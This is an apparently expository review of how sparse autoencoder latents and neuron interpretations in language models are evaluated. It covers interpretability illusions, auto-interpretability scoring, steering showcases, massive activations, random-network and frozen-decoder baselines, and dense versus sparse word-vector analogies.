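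The texts that score highest along a direction can share a theme even if the direction is random. Language models tend to give similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences farthest along any direction are often similar to each other. Which sentences these are depends on the dataset.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that different datasets can each suggest a clear but different label for the same neuron. Its example was neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Among Quora questions, the sentences that activated it most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates, such as "On 15 September 1940". In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

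To see how common this was, the researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT. They collected the ten top sentences for randomly chosen neurons and for random directions, along with sets of ten random sentences. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-ranked or random.

| Sentences shown | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
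|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The neurons look meaningful when compared with random sentences, but they have no advantage over random directions. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Unusual sentences also recurred, with the 1 per cent of Quora sentences farthest from the others filling 48 per cent of the top places. The illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed these sentences.

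Some directions in BERT have a consistent meaning across datasets. The researchers divided the sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common as activation rose. Within a single dataset, 23 to 30 per cent of neuron–word pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9 per cent showed it in all four datasets, but chance alone would produce almost none.

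"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" recommends testing interpretations on several datasets. Its results concern neurons and random directions, whereas sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to separate the concepts that a neuron mixes together. But top examples from one dataset cannot show whether an SAE has done so.

### Scores from top examples and random ones

Reading examples by hand is too slow for thousands of latents, so researchers often use an auto-interpretability score. It measures how well a language model can predict where a latent is active from a written description of the latent. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, calculated it as follows:

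1. GPT-4 reads five of the latent's 20 top text fragments and writes a description.
2. GPT-3.5 uses the description to predict the latent's activation on each token (a word or part of a word) in ten other fragments. Five of these have high activations and five are random.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Including top fragments makes a high correlation easier to reach. In this invented example, each fragment has one activation instead of one per token:

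| | Five top fragments | Five random fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| Predicted activation | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 |

The correlation is 0.97 over all ten fragments and −0.41 over the five random ones. The description does not help predict weak activations, but the large gap between strong and weak activations hides this in the overall correlation.

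When Cunningham and colleagues used only random fragments, scores were significantly lower, but SAE latents still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in early layers. Those alternatives included random directions and the model's own neurons. The choice of fragments therefore inflates scores more clearly than it affects the ranking of methods. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the random-only scores are too low, because ten fragments of 64 tokens will seldom contain a strong activation of a rare latent. This objection is fair, and larger random samples would address it.

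A description can also be too narrow because its writer saw only top examples. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, tested descriptions of more than 500 latents on the whole range of activations. For each latent they used ten texts from each tenth of the range, plus 100 texts on which it was inactive. Descriptions written from top examples were better at ruling out inactive texts but missed more weak activations than descriptions written from the whole range, though some of the latter were too broad to be useful. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test using only the strongest activations would not have revealed this difference.

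### Latents that miss their own concept

Displays of activating texts also leave out texts on which the latent should have been active but was not. Suppose a latent is active on 20 out of 100 harmful requests and on nothing else. Every example in its display would be a harmful request, but a monitor based on it would miss 80 of the 100 requests.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often a latent activates on texts similar to those already known to activate it. They gave a language model 15 short texts that activate a latent and asked it to write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. The method uses no written description of the latent, so a bad description cannot lower the result.

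They applied it to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 latents with an auto-interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6 per cent) were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 (about 2 per cent) on no more than a fifth. The score is a poor predictor of which latents will fail this way, as its correlation with sensitivity was only 0.24.

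To check whether the new texts were just poor imitations, Tian and colleagues asked people to compare texts with a latent's real examples, without telling them where each text came from. Among texts that had failed to activate the latent, the judges found 79 per cent indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 per cent among texts that did activate it. The latent may still respond to some property that people overlook, but then the meaning people assign to it is wrong.

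Tian and colleagues kept 2,061 of the 10,000 latents they drew. They dropped latents with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and latents that were inactive on more than a tenth of their own examples after shortening. They disclose the filter and warn that it may favour simpler latents. The 6 per cent therefore describes only the clearest latents among the fifth that passed. The filter also removed more latents from wider SAEs, yet average sensitivity among the remaining latents still fell as SAEs grew wider.

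### Reproducing features and steering demonstrations

In 2024, the AI company Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a well-known showcase of latents from its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic also used latents for steering, which means raising or lowering a latent's activity while the model writes. When researchers turned up a latent for transit infrastructure, the model's directions to a nearby grocery store changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

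Claude's internals are not public, so Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce these results on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with publicly available SAEs. They reproduced the basic findings. A latent described as "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Turning it up changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. Latents for regret, hypothetical statements and lists also worked as described.

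Other latents did not match their automatically written descriptions:

| Description | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| References to coffee | Active on "coff", including in "coffin". Turning it down made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin" |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | Also active on exposure in photography |
| The word "Morocco" and related concepts | Active on "mor", including in "morsel" |
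| Mentions of climate change and its impacts | Active on 97% of all tokens |
| Mentions of tennis | Changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1 and to tennis at strength 2 |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | Made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird at strengths 2, 5 and 10 |

Small differences between descriptions also did not reliably predict which latent would be most active. One layer had five latents about coffee, and Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to fit each description. The matching latent was the most active for only two of the five lists, compared with an average of one by guessing.

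Ronge and colleagues also selected their examples, and say they lacked the resources for a representative test. The failures they found show that descriptions cannot be trusted without checking, but not how many descriptions are wrong. They argue that for safety-critical uses, even a few easily found failures should cause concern. That seems right, but their results come from a different model and different SAEs, so they do not show that Anthropic's own examples were unreliable.

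Steering demonstrations offer even more choices, including the layer, prompt and strength. Ronge and colleagues' successful demonstrations used a strength of 2 for coffee, 10 for regret and 15 for hypothetical statements. Steering with a latent about coffee's effects on health made the model give coffee as its favourite drink at strength 5 but tea at 6 and 8, and its grammar began to break down at 8. Testing ten prompts at five strengths gives a researcher 50 results to pick from, so even a useless latent may well produce a convincing one by luck.

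Measuring whether steering damages the model does not solve this problem. Anthropic tested 29 latents and found that steering strengths between −5 and 5 had little effect on the model's score on a general knowledge benchmark. Ronge and colleagues observe that latents with hardly any effect on the model would also pass this test.

### Importance rankings and massive activations

Ranking latents by importance can be a less neutral way to choose them than it seems. Researchers often measure a latent's importance by how much worse the model predicts text when they set that latent to zero. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in many models the top of this ranking depends mostly on the SAE's random seed. They trained several SAEs on each model with different seeds, and counted two latents from different runs as a match if their directions had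 a cosine of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random.

The cause is massive activations, extremely large values in a few entries of the model's vectors on certain tokens. They concentrate between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). An SAE can reconstruct this component in many ways.

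Suppose the signal is (10, 0). One latent with direction (1, 0) and activity 10 can produce it. Two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with activity 8.33, can also produce it, because their second entries cancel. Removing the first of these two leaves (5, −6.67), which has half the signal and a large error in the second entry. The removed latent looks vital largely because it was cancelling the other's second entry. Consistent with this, Delisle and Tan found that removing only the part of each top latent's contribution that lay outside PC1 caused 88 to 100 per cent of the damage caused by removing the whole latent.

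Most of their SAEs were TopK SAEs, which limit how many latents can be active at once but not how strongly they activate. The standard penalty on total activity discourages such cancelling pairs, because the pair in the example needs a total activity of 16.7, while the single latent needs only 10. On GPT-2, adding this penalty raised the share of top-50 latents with a match from 6 to 95 per cent.

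Massive activations also inflate the share of variance that an SAE explains, a common measure of its quality. Let w be PC1's share of the variance. If the SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, then

unexplained share outside PC1 ≈ unexplained share overall / (1 − w)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, w is about 0.999, and the unexplained share of variance is about 890 times as large outside PC1 as overall. An SAE that explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance left 33 per cent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

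Delisle and Tan propose training the SAE on vectors without PC1 and adding PC1 back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 latents with a match from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. For an existing SAE, researchers can get similar results by excluding latents aligned with PC1 from the ranking. These make up less than 4 per cent of live latents.

Delisle and Tan also tested behaviour, because a latent that reappears in every run may not be useful. They picked five latents from the top 50 of each ranking and used them to try to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. With the original ranking, this never worked on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. Leaving out the PC1 latents raised the success rate to 9, 32 and 4 per cent respectively. On Gemma-2-2B, it was about 64 per cent with either ranking.

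The ranking problem did not affect the Gemma models or SAEs trained with the standard penalty. Some published SAEs, including the Llama ones that Ronge and colleagues used, explain nearly the same share of variance with or without PC1.

### The case for showcases

Selected examples are enough to support some claims. One latent that is active on mentions of coffee in three languages shows that such latents exist. Selected examples can also suggest hypotheses for a larger test. In the post *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* (2024), Kissane and colleagues say that they highlight the most interesting latents. Some of these belong to a family that uses a sequence's earlier appearance in the text to predict how it continues. They then searched one layer for more members of the family, and 117 of 158 candidates passed an automatic test, while none of the latents in a randomly chosen comparison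 group did.

The same post lets readers browse the first 30 latents in each layer. It also admits that the families the researchers expected to find are probably overrepresented. Several other papers disclose how they chose their latents:

| Paper | Latents shown or rated | Latents left out |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | The first five in the SAE's arbitrary order | Those active in fewer than 20 of 50,000 fragments |
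| Paulo and colleagues | A random choice among those active on four words of one sentence | Those with low activations |
| Kissane and colleagues | 30 random ones per layer | Dead ones |
| Tian and colleagues | 2,061 of 10,000 random ones | Rare ones, and those often inactive on their own shortened examples |

The first five latents in Cunningham and colleagues' SAE had auto-interpretability scores of 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, which look much worse than the scores of hand-picked examples would. The same paper presents a latent for apostrophes as a case study. According to an appendix, the researchers found it by giving the model a sentence with an apostrophe and looking for the latents most active there. The latent they present ranked third, after one that mainly responded to an unusually large entry of the activation vector and another for apostrophes in names like O'Brien.

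Random samples have limits too. Kissane and colleagues sampled 30 latents from one layer of GPT-2 Small and rated 60 per cent of them as interpretable, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 41 to 77 per cent. The two raters were co-authors and inspected the latents together, so their judgements were not independent. A larger sample with outside raters would give a more reliable percentage, but it would still not show how many latents would look as interpretable in an SAE trained on a network with random weights.

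## Trained networks against random ones

SAEs can find latents that look meaningful even in a network that has learned nothing. A high interpretability score is therefore evidence of a learned concept only if latents from untrained networks score lower.

Some researchers have compared the trained network with one given random weights. Others have kept the trained network and fixed parts of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) at random values, which tests whether the SAE's own training matters.

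### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal predicted the emotional situations. These results appeared because the analysis ran a separate test on each of thousands of small volumes of the brain without correcting for the number of tests.

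*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" to mean any analysis that finds an explanation in a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. Its own example uses a copy of the language model BERT with random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the vectors in each sentence and computed the principal components at every layer. They tested whether each component correlated with the review being positive or negative, and some correlations had p-values below 0.05.

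For example, 600 tests, from 12 layers with 50 components each, would produce about 30 such correlations by chance. The researchers deliberately left out the correction to copy the mistake in the salmon analysis, and they do not expect the correlations to remain significant after correction. This part of the demonstration therefore shows only that an uncorrected analysis is unreliable.

They also trained a probe on the random network's vectors, and it predicted sentiment better than chance on held-out sentences. A random network still gives each word a consistent vector, so the average for a sentence depends on which words it contains. The probe can learn that sentences containing "terrible" tend to be negative. This accuracy is real and would remain after a correction for multiple tests, but none of it comes from BERT's training.

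To separate the two sources of accuracy, the researchers compared trained networks with 100 random ones, using the permutation p-value.

| What the probe predicted | Trained network | Compared with guessing | Compared with 100 random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Every layer was far better | No layer was distinguishable |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Every layer was better | Only the middle layers were better |
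| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M | Far better | The final layers were clearly better |

Despite the sentiment result, BERT's training may have taught it something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and a test with more than 1,000 sentences might have detected it.

For places, the random networks kept the trained word embeddings and had random weights only in later layers. A probe on the embeddings explained about 45 per cent of the variation in coordinates, and passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. The comparison therefore measures only what training adds in the later layers. It understates the effect of training as a whole, because the random networks also had the spatial information that training put into the embeddings.

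### Random transformers with high scores

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the same kind of test on SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of language models with published weights from before and after training, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained separate SAEs on five versions of each model:

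| Version | Weights | Input embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step-0 | The model's own weights before training | The same |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | Random, in the same way |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Random, in the same way | Trained |
| Control | Trained | New random noise each time a token occurs |

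For each SAE, Heap and colleagues drew 100 latents at random and had a language model describe each one. They then gave the model texts with some tokens marked and had it predict, from the description, whether the marked tokens were those on which the latent was active. They scored these predictions by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the vectors were also broadly similar between the two versions. The results held with SAEs trained on ten times as much text and, on one of the smaller models, with SAEs of several sizes.

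The control fails despite its trained weights, while the random versions succeed. In this experiment, a high score depended on giving each token a consistent vector, not on training the network. The control also shows that the score has some meaning, because a description generator cannot score highly on inputs that have no consistent connection to the text.

The step-0 models differed more from the trained models than the re-randomised ones did. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because training changes the size of the weights, and their re-randomised models keep the trained sizes. Two kinds of "random" network can therefore produce different results.

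### A measure that separates them

Heap and colleagues expected trained networks to have more abstract latents, so they measured how many different tokens each latent responds to. For each token t, let p(t) be its share of the latent's total activation across the latent's top examples. The token entropy is

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

A latent that is active only on "Paris" has an entropy of 0 bits. A latent whose activation is spread equally over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

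| Version | Interpretability score | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | High | Rises in later layers |
| Random weights | Close to the trained score in large models | Low, with no similar rise |
| Noise control | Near chance | High throughout |

Entropy shows a difference between trained and random networks that the interpretability score misses. Many latents in the random networks respond to one or a few tokens, and a description like "active on the word Paris" is easy to write and apply. A latent for expressions of regret is harder to describe, so it may score lower even though it is more interesting. A commenter in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that other researchers consider the result valid but partly due to how descriptions are written and scored.

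High entropy alone does not show that a latent is meaningful, because a latent can respond to many tokens when it represents a broad concept or when it represents nothing, as in the noise control. The entropy measure, which Heap and colleagues present as preliminary, is useful only alongside the interpretability score.

Their claim is about average scores, and they do not claim that SAEs find nothing beyond what a random network contains. The average over 100 latents could match a random network's even if some of the trained network's latents were unlike anything in the random one.

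### What a random network preserves

Random layers can preserve a surprising amount of structure. Suppose the vector x for a piece of text is a sum of a few directions from a long list. In matrix form, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z is mostly zeros. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but z is the same. If one entry of z was active on "Paris" before the random layer, it is still active on "Paris" afterwards, and an SAE trained on the output may find it.

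Real networks also have nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed synthetic data through small networks with random weights. Before this step, SAEs needed fewer active latents to reconstruct data built from sparse features than to reconstruct Gaussian noise equally well. Afterwards the difference was much smaller, and the noise had become easier to represent sparsely. When they repeated the test with GloVe word vectors, both the vectors and the noise became easier to represent.

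Random networks may therefore preserve sparse structure in text, create sparse structure, or both. Heap and colleagues do not determine which matters more in transformers. The noise control suggests that sparsity created by the network is not enough for a high interpretability score, although that control used trained weights rather than random ones.

If the structure comes from the text, an SAE can correctly find it even in a random network. A latent for "Paris" accurately describes the data, but it would be a mistake to credit the latent to the network's training.

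Two earlier studies that Heap and colleagues discuss found clearer differences between trained and random networks. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic found that auto-interpretability scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Many latents in the random transformer responded to single tokens, such as "span" and "file", and the researchers could not make much sense of the others. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one.

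A difference between chess and ordinary text could explain this. A text about serendipity is likely to contain the word "serendipity", but no single move in a game record shows that a knight is attacking two pieces at once. A network has to compute that from earlier moves, which random layers are unlikely to do.

The one-layer result fits a trend in Heap and colleagues' data, where random versions of the smallest model scored relatively low and the gap between random and trained models narrowed as the models got larger. They speculate that this is because larger SAEs have more specific latents. Their SAEs had 64 latents for every dimension of the model's vectors, or 32,768 for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger SAE had room for a latent per token. The explanation is plausible, but testing it would require SAEs of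 the same size on models of different sizes.

### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

In real networks, nobody knows the true features, so researchers often judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs the network's vectors. The usual measure is explained variance. If x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x, and x̄ is the average vector,

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

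It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always returns the average.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether an SAE that reconstructs its data well has found the right features. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features and built each data point by adding about 20 of them together. They then trained SAEs with the same number of latents, about 20 of which could be active at once. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8.

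| How common the features were | SAE design | Explained variance | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally common | BatchTopK | 67% | 3 of 3,200 |
| All equally common | JumpReLU | 67% | 3 of 3,200 |
| From very rare to common | BatchTopK | 71% | 297 of 3,200 (9%) |
| From very rare to common | JumpReLU | 71% | 225 of 3,200 (7%) |

When features varied in frequency, three of the four designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of them. The exception was TopK, which limits the number of active latents for each input separately. BatchTopK limits the average number over a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

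The recovered features were almost all among the most common, so the percentage depends on whether one counts features or their occurrences. In the simulation, the most common 9 per cent of features account for about 60 per cent of all occurrences, because the rarest appear only about three times in a million data points. An SAE that recovers 9 per cent of the features can therefore account for much of the activity in the data. It still misses most of the features, and a researcher may care about a rare one.

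The task is also hard because an SAE's encoder, which computes one weighted sum per latent, would often select the wrong features even with the right directions. Suppose the encoder has all 3,200 correct directions and each active feature has a strength of 1. A feature's dot product with a data point that contains it averages 1. For absent features, the dot products average 0, with a standard deviation of about √(20/100), or 0.45. About 40 absent features will have a dot product above 1 by chance, compared with about 10 of the 20 that are present.

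Difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, because TopK did much better. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark whose features are correlated, as real ones probably are. Three of the SAEs explained between 89 and 90 per cent of the variance. The average cosine between a true feature and the nearest latent was 0.49 for BatchTopK, 0.50 for JumpReLU and 0.64 for TopK. Explained variance is therefore little help in telling which of these SAEs found the features best.

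### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that could learn less. In each, they set part of the SAE at random and restricted its training:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions stay random, but the encoder learns when to activate them.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine when each latent is active stay random, but the thresholds and the latents' directions can change.
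- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the latents' directions start out random and may move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

The language models in these baselines were fully trained, so the baselines test something different from Heap and colleagues' random transformers. A frozen SAE can score well because the language model has learned something useful. Bolukbasi and colleagues had found something similar in BERT, where the top examples for random directions looked as meaningful as those for neurons.

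The abstract reports that the baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The interpretability score is a language model's accuracy at picking out the texts that activate a latent, given a description of that latent. Sparse probing picks the latent that best separates examples with and without a concept, and predicts the concept from that latent alone. Causal editing changes latents to alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as which language its people speak.

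Most of the detailed results are for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline achieves all three headline scores. The scores for interpretability and causal editing come from the soft-frozen decoder, while the score for sparse probing comes from the frozen decoder. Taking the best baseline for each measure makes the baselines look stronger than any one of them is, much as choosing the best of twelve layers makes a trained model look stronger.

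The fully frozen versions are clearly worse at reconstruction. With the JumpReLU design, a frozen decoder explains 58 per cent of the variance and a trained SAE 85 per cent, so the frozen one leaves almost three times as much unexplained. Korznikov and colleagues also improved the frozen decoder's reconstruction somewhat by drawing its directions to match the covariance of the model's real vectors. When they drew directions uniformly for the BatchTopK version, its explained variance fell from 57 to 43 per cent.

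The frozen encoder's latents were also much less interpretable, with only about 30 per cent scoring above 0.7. Guessing would score 0.5, because half the texts in the test activate the latent.

The causal editing score has a similar floor. It averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing would score about 0 on the first and 1 on the second, averaging near 0.5. The trained SAE scores 0.22 above that floor, the frozen encoder 0.14 and the frozen decoder only 0.05. On a later layer of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53, and fully frozen ones between 0.48 and 0.50. These scores are close because hardly any of the SAEs could make the edits, so they are weak evidence that random directions are as good as learned ones.

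Korznikov and colleagues tested the differences statistically, using three training runs of each SAE. The trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The SAEs may still have differed in the other comparisons, because tests with three runs can detect only fairly large differences. Six of the ten non-significant results for causal editing involved the soft-frozen decoder.

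### How far soft-frozen directions can move

A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. Korznikov and colleagues describe movements within this limit as "vanishingly small adjustments", but in a space with thousands of dimensions they leave room for a lot of learning. If r is a latent's starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it, the latent may move to

0.8r + 0.6u

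This new direction has a cosine of 0.6 with u. Gemma's vectors have 2,304 numbers, so cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of about 0.02. If u is a real feature, the latent can be almost 29 standard deviations closer to it than expected by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has a chance below 10⁻³¹⁵ of lying within 37 degrees of any of the 73,728 starting directions. They conclude that the SAE must succeed by combining nearly random directions. The calculation shows that no latent is likely to match the feature exactly, but it does not rule out a partial match with a cosine of 0.6, which may be enough for a good score.

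They also varied the limit. The table adds their result for a decoder that was fully frozen at uniformly random directions.

| Largest permitted movement | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 18 degrees | 69% | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 26 degrees | 73% | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 37 degrees | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The soft-frozen decoder, whose directions can move by up to 18 degrees, closes 62 per cent of the gap in explained variance between frozen and fully trained decoders, and about three quarters of the gap in causal editing. Small movements therefore account for much of what the SAE learns. This makes the soft-frozen decoder a poor proxy for an SAE that has learned nothing, so its interpretability score of 0.87 is weak evidence that learned directions are unnecessary.

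The critique is stronger on sparse probing, where the limit barely changes the score and a fully frozen decoder performs almost as well as a trained one. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance, whether or not their directions are learned. When the probe used the best five latents, the trained SAE's lead over the frozen decoder grew from 0.03 to 0.05.

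The February 2026 version of the paper concludes that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. A later version describes the findings as a critique of evaluation methods and explicitly states that they are not a verdict on SAEs. The experiments better support the later wording.

In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) tested which properties of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) come from training by comparing it with an SAE whose decoder was random and frozen. They studied embeddings of small patches of land, made from satellite images. In the AlphaEarth embeddings, 88 per cent of the trained SAE's latents matched at most one of 20 groups of concepts, such as water or cropland, while a typical dimension of the original embeddings matched 12. This is not good evidence that training separated the concepts, because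 most of the latents matched no group at all and the SAE with the frozen decoder showed the same pattern. Benson and colleagues attribute the pattern to sparsity. Training did improve reconstruction, leaving an eighth as much variance unexplained as the frozen decoder did.

### Latents that reappear in other runs

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, later found a measure that distinguishes SAEs of trained networks from SAEs of random ones. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the SAE's random starting weights. They matched latents between runs by the same rule as Delisle and Tan, a cosine of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, and about half of the latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of them.

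When the procedure was repeated on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that consistently reappeared fell sharply over a wide range of cosine thresholds. SAEs trained on the random network could still get high auto-interpretability scores, which extends Heap and colleagues' finding to another model.

These results also count against the idea that SAE latents generally stay near their random starting directions. Suppose two latents start roughly perpendicular to each other and to a feature, and each moves 37 degrees towards that feature. Each then has a cosine of about 0.6 with the feature, but their cosine with each other is only about 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. For that second cosine to reach 0.7, the latents would normally have to move farther. Gerasimov and colleagues used a different language model and smaller SAEs than Korznikov and colleagues, so the two sets of SAEs may have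 behaved differently.

Training length may also matter. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) compares the similarity between SAEs from different runs with the similarity between random sets of directions. In short training runs, reconstruction could appear to have stopped improving while the similarity between SAEs was still within 1.5 per cent of the random level. Longer training made their directions more alike, but agreement improved more slowly on when latents were active and what they did.

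Stability also depends on the SAE's design. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, 81 per cent of latents were stable in an SAE with the standard penalty on total activity, compared with 52 per cent in a TopK SAE with a similar number of active latents. The TopK SAE explained 89 per cent of the variance, compared with 83 per cent for the other SAE.

A latent that doesn't reappear in another run may still reflect something real. Gerasimov and colleagues generated data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in the same plane. SAEs found the other 80 in almost every run. Latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because runs divided the plane differently.

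## Comparing dense and sparse representations under different metrics

A dense vector has mostly non-zero entries, and a sparse vector has mostly zeros. The vectors inside a language model are dense, and so are word2vec embeddings. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns a dense vector into a sparse one, in the hope that each of the few active latents will stand for one concept. Researchers had compared dense and sparse vectors for single words years before they applied SAEs to language models. In both settings, which type of vector scored better has often depended on the metric.

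### Adding and multiplying similarities

Before word2vec, researchers usually built word vectors by counting. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, tested whether count vectors also solve analogies. Each word's vector had one entry for every possible context, meaning a particular word at a particular position up to two places away. The entry was the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the word and the context, or zero if the PMI was negative. Each vector had about 758,000 entries, of which 1,595 were non-zero on average. For comparison, they trained 600-entry word2vec embeddings on the same Wikipedia text.

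Dense and sparse vectors were both scored with the usual analogy formula, which adds and subtracts similarities, and with 3CosMul, which multiplies and divides them. In every case, the three words given in the analogy question were excluded as possible answers.

| Test set | Scoring rule | Dense (word2vec) | Sparse (counts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Usual formula | 62.7% | 45.1% |
| Google | 3CosMul | 66.7% | 68.2% |
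| 8,000 grammatical questions | Usual formula | 54.0% | 29.0% |
| 8,000 grammatical questions | 3CosMul | 59.1% | 56.8% |

On the Google set, multiplying instead of adding turned an 18-point lead for the dense vectors into a small lead for the sparse ones. On the grammatical questions, the same change cut the dense vectors' lead from 25 points to 2.

The question "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?" shows why the two rules can disagree. The correct answer is Iraq, and the main rival is Mosul, a large Iraqi city. The sparse vectors gave these cosines:

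| Candidate | With England | With Baghdad | With London | England + Baghdad − London | England × Baghdad / London |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 0.049 | 0.206 | 0.038 | 0.217 | 0.259 |
| Mosul | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.236 |

3CosMul adds 0.001 to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Addition compares differences in similarity. Mosul is more similar to Baghdad than Iraq is by 0.038, while Iraq is more similar to England than Mosul is by only 0.018, so Mosul wins. Multiplication compares ratios. Iraq is 58 per cent more similar to England than Mosul is, while Mosul is only 18 per cent more similar to Baghdad than Iraq is, so Iraq wins even though its greater similarity to London counts against it.

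The usual formula also picks Mosul with the dense vectors. Levy and Goldberg report that 3CosMul corrects this error too, scoring the correct answer 0.736 and Mosul 0.691, but those scores come from the raw cosines. The cosines of dense vectors can be negative, so in their experiments they converted each cosine x to (x + 1)/2 before multiplying. With that conversion, Mosul still scores higher, 0.87 to 0.83. The conversion moves small similarities close to 0.5 and so shrinks the ratios between them. This may partly explain why 3CosMul gained only 4 to 5 points with dense vectors and 23 to 28 with sparse ones.

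The sparse vectors' lead on the Google set also depends on counting every question equally. Nearly a quarter of the questions are about the world's capitals, on which the sparse vectors scored 93 per cent and the dense ones 78. If each of the 14 categories counts equally instead, the dense vectors lead by 63.0 to 60.6 per cent.

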